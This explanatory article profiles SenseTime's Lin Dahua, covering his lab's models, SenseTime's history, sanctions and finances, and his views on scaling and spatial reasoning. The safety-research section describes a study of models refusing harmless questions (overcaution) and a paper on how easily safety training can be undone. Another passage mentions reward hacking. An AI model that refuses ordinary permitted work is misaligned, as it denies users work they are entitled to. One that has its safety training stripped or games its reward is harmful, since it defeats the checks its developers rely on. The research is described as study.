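| MT-Bench (out of 10) | AI model | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | AI model | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (accuracy, %) | Fixed rules | 48.7 | 42.2 |

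The gains on the first two tests were large, and the AlpacaEval result was the best among the models compared, a good result for an open model of this size in early 2024. However, AI models judged all four tests on which the score rose. The score fell on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. RLHF may therefore have improved the style of the answers more than how accurately they followed instructions. Cai and colleagues did not test the repeated rounds separately, so it is unclear how much those rounds contributed.

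### Safety research

Lin co-wrote *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examines why models trained to be harmless refuse harmless questions, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The researchers found that the word "kill" influenced a model's safety judgement about equally whether the sentence was about a program or a person, and that a system prompt stressing safety made such words more influential. Their remedy needs no retraining. At each step, it compares the model's scores for the next word with and without the safety prompt, then subtracts 2.5 times the difference from the scores with the prompt. If the prompt raises "Sorry" from 2 to 4 and lowers "Sure" from 2 to 1, the adjusted scores are −1 and 3.5, so the model answers. Across eight models, the average refusal rate fell from about 37% to 5% on one set of harmless questions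 and from about 28% to 7% on another. For the first InternLM model, it fell from 44.8% to 2.0% on the first set. The four models tested on dangerous questions answered almost as safely as before. Lin is the last of ten authors, but the corresponding authors are Gui Tao and Zhao Xun, and the first author was an intern at the laboratory. Lin is also the last author of *Shadow Alignment* (2023), on how easily people can undo a model's safety training. His co-authorship shows what his group studied but doesn't establish his personal position on AI safety.

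### Later models

The laboratory has since concentrated on models for science. *Intern-S1* (2025) presents a model with 241 billion parameters that handles text, images, molecular structures and measurements over time. Its language component is Alibaba's Qwen3, which the team trained further on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. The model is a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, so about 28 billion parameters are active at a time.

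The training method had also changed by Intern-S1, which was trained on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. Answers that could be checked, as in mathematics, were scored using rules, checking models or feedback from the task itself. A reward model scored only the tasks that are hard to check, such as conversation and creative writing. This makes reward hacking harder, because a check for the correct answer is more difficult to cheat than a prediction of what people will like.

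*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter version of Intern-S1. The team added experts and divided them into eight groups, and the model uses one expert from each group for every token. Each group runs on its own device, so every device gets the same amount of work and none runs out of memory from too many tokens needing its experts. On 21 biology tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 against 39.24 for a specialised model trained on the same underlying data, and it did better on 17 of them. The team takes this as evidence that general models can beat specialised ones, but Intern-S1-Pro also had better-worded training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality.

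Lin is an author of both papers, as is Zhou Bowen. One author list is in alphabetical order and the other is in reverse alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show how much Lin contributed.

More releases followed Intern-S1-Pro in 2026. In July the laboratory presented a 397-billion-parameter model for scientific agents, according to 网易 (NetEase)'s *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026). On 17 July it also launched a platform that connects its science models to analysis tools, experimental data and automated equipment, as 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台* (2026). In September Zhao Guangli (赵广立) reported in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026) that two more of the laboratory's models could now be downloaded. Intern-S2 is for long research tasks and matches Gemini 3.1 Pro on advanced mathematics. Atria Dawn Preview, an agent model for research and engineering, builds on the 744-billion-parameter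 GLM-5.2 and came first on five of 16 benchmarks. It is unclear whether Lin worked on any of these releases.

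## SenseTime and Lin's stated views on AI

SenseTime grew out of MMLab in 2014. That year Tang's team at CUHK developed DeepID, a face recognition algorithm that could tell faces apart with 99.15% accuracy and beat Facebook's DeepFace. The South China Morning Post describes this as the company's breakthrough. Lin probably had little to do with DeepID, as he worked in Chicago until August 2014. The parent company dates from 15 October, according to the *History and Corporate Structure* chapter of SenseTime's prospectus for its 2021 share sale. In the *Business* chapter, the company credits its start to Tang and "other core members of the lab".

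In CUHK's 2022 profile, Lin said he went into business because he believed AI could reach its full potential only through commercialisation. He came to this view after seeing American laboratories turn AI research into commercial products during his doctorate.

### Was Lin a co-founder?

SenseTime now calls Lin a co-founder, but its prospectus does not clearly support this. The prospectus chapter *Directors and Senior Management* names Tang as the founder and Xu Li (the chief executive), Wang Xiaogang (then chief scientist), Xu Bing and Yang Fan as co-founders. Lin's absence from the chapter is only weak evidence that he was not a co-founder, because it covers only directors and senior managers, and he was neither at the time.

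In May 2022, CUHK described Lin as a co-founder of SenseTime, and SenseTime did the same in a stock-exchange filing of 29 May 2024, *Proposed Appointment of Executive Director*. The filing dates his role to November 2014, a month after the parent company was formed. If that is right, Lin joined before Xu Li (March 2015) and Wang (October 2016), whom the prospectus counts as co-founders, so the label seems reasonable by the company's own standards.

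The filing also implies that he has been chief scientist for "AI infrastructure and Large Model" since 2014. Hardly anyone was talking about large models then, so the date probably refers to when he joined.

### Posts and shares

Lin plans SenseTime's research and development in large models and in AI infrastructure, the computing centres and software that train and run them. Moomoo's *SenseTime-W (00020) issued an announcement, appointing Lin Dahua as an executive director* reports that he became an executive director on 26 June 2024, when shareholders approved a three-year term. His appointment brought the number of executive directors back to four, as in 2021, when Tang was one of them. Lin receives a salary and can receive a bonus, but no director's fee. By 2026 SenseTime's website listed him as chief scientist and executive vice president.

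At the time of his nomination he owned 98.4 million Class B shares, about 0.29% of the company's shares. Each carries one vote, while the Class A shares that Xu Li and Wang hold carry ten on most matters. In September 2025 shareholders approved a much larger award to Lin of 200 million share units, according to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*. The units convert into shares every six months between 2026 and 2031, but only if performance meets the board's targets. The full award equals about 0.5% of the shares in issue at the end of 2025 and would have been worth about HK$524 million at the share price just before the vote. Wang and Yang received the same number of units, and Xu Li received three times as many.

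Lin is also the "responsible person" for the CUHK-SenseTime Joint Laboratory. CUHK researchers have listed it as their affiliation on computer vision papers, but SenseTime's filings do not describe the laboratory's budget, its staff or who owns the results.

### Sanctions and finances

The United States has sanctioned SenseTime twice. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, saying it was implicated in human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. On 10 December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime Group Limited to a list of "Chinese military-industrial complex" companies, saying it had developed face recognition that could identify Uyghurs. The company called the accusations unfounded. SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021) states that the company's products are for civilian and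 commercial use and not for any military application.

The Treasury's decision bars Americans from trading the public securities of the company it names, SenseTime Group Limited. That company is a subsidiary with no public securities, so SenseTime's lawyers concluded that Americans could still buy shares in the parent. SenseTime excluded them from its share sale anyway. Lung and Li (2021) reported in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors* that the sale restarted within days. Trading began in Hong Kong on 30 December.

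Before the sale, SenseTime had raised about $5.2 billion in 12 funding rounds. Its revenue fell from RMB4.7 billion in 2021 to RMB3.4 billion in 2023, then recovered to RMB5.0 billion in 2025. The journalist T. K. Lin reported in *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth* that generative AI made up more than 70% of 2025 revenue. The annual loss shrank from RMB6.5 billion in 2023 to RMB1.8 billion in 2025. Quartr's *SenseTime Group H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports a profit of RMB617 million for the first half of 2026, the company's first since its listing, though part of it came from investment gains.

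### The race to train the next model

Lin discussed the state of the industry in an interview for the talk show 科技漫谈. Zhou published a detailed account of the interview on 20 November 2026. Lin questioned many AI companies' assumption that they can spread the very high cost of training a good model over the many customers who later use it. He thinks it may not hold, because a company that doesn't train the next model will fall behind one that does.

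Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and earns $10 million a month after running costs, so that it pays for itself in ten months. If a rival releases a better model after six months and the customers leave, the company has recovered only $60 million and has to train another model, probably at a higher price. The damage depends on how quickly customers switch and whether revenue grows faster than training costs. Lin's argument therefore shows only that endless retraining can stop a company from recovering its costs.

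He also finds the race to copy new models in China "quite tiring" and thinks it makes lasting value hard to build. When an American laboratory releases a new kind of model, several Chinese companies typically announce products based on the same approach within two or three months. When ten companies pursue the same niche, being first is not worth much. He favors staying with one direction for a long time.

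Lin also considers competition over parameter counts unhealthy when everyone pursues it blindly. He pointed out that several developers had recently released mid-sized models, and that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash performs better than its earlier, larger V4.0 Pro. He attributed much of the waste in very large models to impurities and conflicting material in their training data, which can leave a company with an expensive, disappointing model.

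The DeepSeek example shows that better training can make up for a smaller size, but the two models belong to different generations, so size may still matter. A fairer test would compare a small and a large model trained with the same methods and data, and the larger one might still perform better.

Lin had seen a similar problem in the previous wave of AI, when SenseTime collected data and then trained, tuned and tested a new model for almost every project. In the 2022 profile he said the aim was a base model that would work in 100 or 1,000 different settings. SenseTime's prospectus describes the same plan of training one large vision model, then adapting it to each task with a small amount of extra data. By mid-2021 the company had developed more than 22,000 commercial models. Large models have reduced the need for separate projects, but Lin complains that companies now compete on parameters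 instead.

### Products and research without products

Lin learned from SenseTime's first chatbot, 商量, that a good model was not enough. The chatbot came out in early 2023 and was much like its competitors. It made things up when asked to recommend nearby restaurants. Lin blamed this partly on the model and partly on SenseTime's lack of the maps and reviews that such a service needs. At the end of 2023, the company narrowed its focus to office work and entertainment.

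The entertainment product, Seko, helps people make short dramas. When ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in early 2026, investors kept asking Lin whether Seko could compete, and some of the team wondered whether to continue. They decided the two products did different jobs. Seedance produces very good 30-second clips, whereas a drama of 100 episodes also needs a script, a storyboard and characters who look the same throughout. Seko handles that process and uses Seedance and other models to render the pictures. Lin said Seko's user base had grown seven- or eightfold in 2026. Building the workflow is also one answer to the retraining problem, since a company can leave the expense of developing the best video generator to others.

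Lin generalized from this that work improves only through a "closed loop" with users, and that a company without one is merely chasing leaderboards. But he said that SenseTime still puts 20% of its resources into research not tied to a product, however its business is doing. It is unclear what total the 20% refers to.

These two positions conflict on their face, because research without a product has no users to learn from. Lin uses a different test for it, which has two steps:

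1. Try the strongest existing models and find something that they do badly.
2. Ask whether more data of the same kind would fix it. If so, the work may be useful but is unlikely to reveal a new principle. If not, it may be worth pursuing.

He traces this approach to Tang, who rarely asked his students about technical details. Tang wanted them to explain in a sentence or two how their work differed fundamentally from everyone else's. The emphasis on practical difference fits Lin's shift to using far fewer equations in his papers after 2013.

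### Why language is not enough

Lin defines intelligence as the ability to interact with the world. It combines perception, memory, multi-step reasoning and giving instructions, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. He says models have overtaken ordinary people at mathematics, programming and long tasks in text or code, and sometimes come close to the best experts. Spatial and physical intelligence are at an early stage, and robots can still do only simple things.

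Lin considers language perhaps the densest carrier of human knowledge, but he thinks it leaves things out. For example, if the best available model described a portrait photograph in more than a thousand words, an image generator working from that description alone would be very unlikely to produce the same photograph. He concludes that language and images complement each other, since language is better for programming and logic, while images are better for spatial structure, visual detail and beauty.

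The example shows that descriptions lose information, but whether a system needs the lost information depends on the task. A doctor can diagnose a fracture from a good written report without being able to redraw the X-ray, but a robot reaching for a cup needs to know exactly where the cup is. The argument is therefore much stronger for robots than for intelligence in general.

### Does scaling fail for spatial reasoning?

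Spatial reasoning is the main research direction that SenseTime chose with the two-step test. Lin's most surprising claim is that the "scaling law" breaks down there. A scaling law is an observed regularity in how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. For data, a common form is

$$E(D) = E_\infty + kD^{-b},$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $E_\infty$ is the error that no amount of data would remove, and $k$ and $b$ are positive constants. If $b$ = 0.1, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the avoidable error. Progress can therefore be slow without breaking the law. Lin's claim is stronger, because he says that adding data made the models less reliable.

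The task was perspective-taking, which means working out how a scene looks from somewhere else. People do this without thinking when they expect an object to look smaller as they walk away from it. Lin's team found that none of the models of the time could do it, including the best of them, Google's Gemini. Gemini could recognise a black sheep in a picture but couldn't describe how the sheep would look from another angle. When the team added more relevant data, the answers became "more and more confused".

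Lin's explanation is that the models learn to connect images with meanings. A black sheep is a black sheep whether it is seen from nearby or far away. Training on such examples rewards a model for giving the same answer from every viewpoint, so it learns to ignore the information that perspective-taking requires, and more examples strengthen this tendency.

This argument is plausible, but it concerns the kind of data rather than the amount. More examples that show the same sheep from several known positions might well help, because they would reward a model for keeping track of the viewpoint. Zhou also reports no figures for the test, so it is hard to judge how large the decline was or whether it would appear in other models.

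Lin's other example is a photograph of a six-fingered hand, which GPT, Gemini and Grok all said had five fingers. According to Lin, they recognised a hand and then relied on what they had learned about hands instead of counting. Suppose a model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hand having six fingers, and the picture is 50 times as likely if the hand has six fingers as if it has five. The combined odds of six fingers are about 1 to 20, so the model answers five despite the evidence in the picture.

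Lin conceded that the latest models have probably fixed this, but he thinks they still translate the picture into meanings and then reason from the translation. It is unclear whether any fix came from more data or a new design. A new design would support his view, but if more data was enough, then by his own test the problem was not the kind that reveals a new principle.

SenseTime's recent models don't settle the question either. In November 2025 it released SenseNova-SI, a family of models for spatial reasoning. According to SenseTime's annual report, version 1.3 ranked first among comparable models on a combination of spatial tests as of February 2026, and beat Gemini 3 Pro on several of them. This is evidence that specialised training can improve spatial reasoning, but a ranking does not show how performance changes with the amount of data. Lin also warns against relying on leaderboard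 results of this kind.

The company's new design, NEO, is closer to his argument. Most models that handle images have a separate encoder, which summarises a picture before passing it to a language model. If the summary leaves out the viewpoint, the language model can't recover it. NEO processes text and images together from the start. SenseTime says NEO matches similar models with a tenth of the data and computing power. It also promised that a second version, due in the second quarter of 2026, would demonstrate a new scaling law for this type of model. SenseTime therefore seems to think that scaling works with the right design, which is a more modest claim than saying it fails for spatial reasoning.

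Lin also says that OpenAI's GPT-6 proved the value of SenseTime's direction. Zhou mentions two features that people discussed after its release, a recurrent design and an ability to control robots that came from training on large amounts of data about physical action. The robot control supports Lin's view that spatial ability is important, but it counts against the idea that more data doesn't help.

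### Safety and regulation

None of these remarks are about AI safety, risk or regulation. Zhou mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Many safety researchers consider this dangerous, but Zhou discusses it only as another crowded market that Chinese companies are rushing into. SenseTime says a United Nations guide on AI strategies cited its code of ethics in 2021, but the code is company policy, not a statement of Lin's own views.
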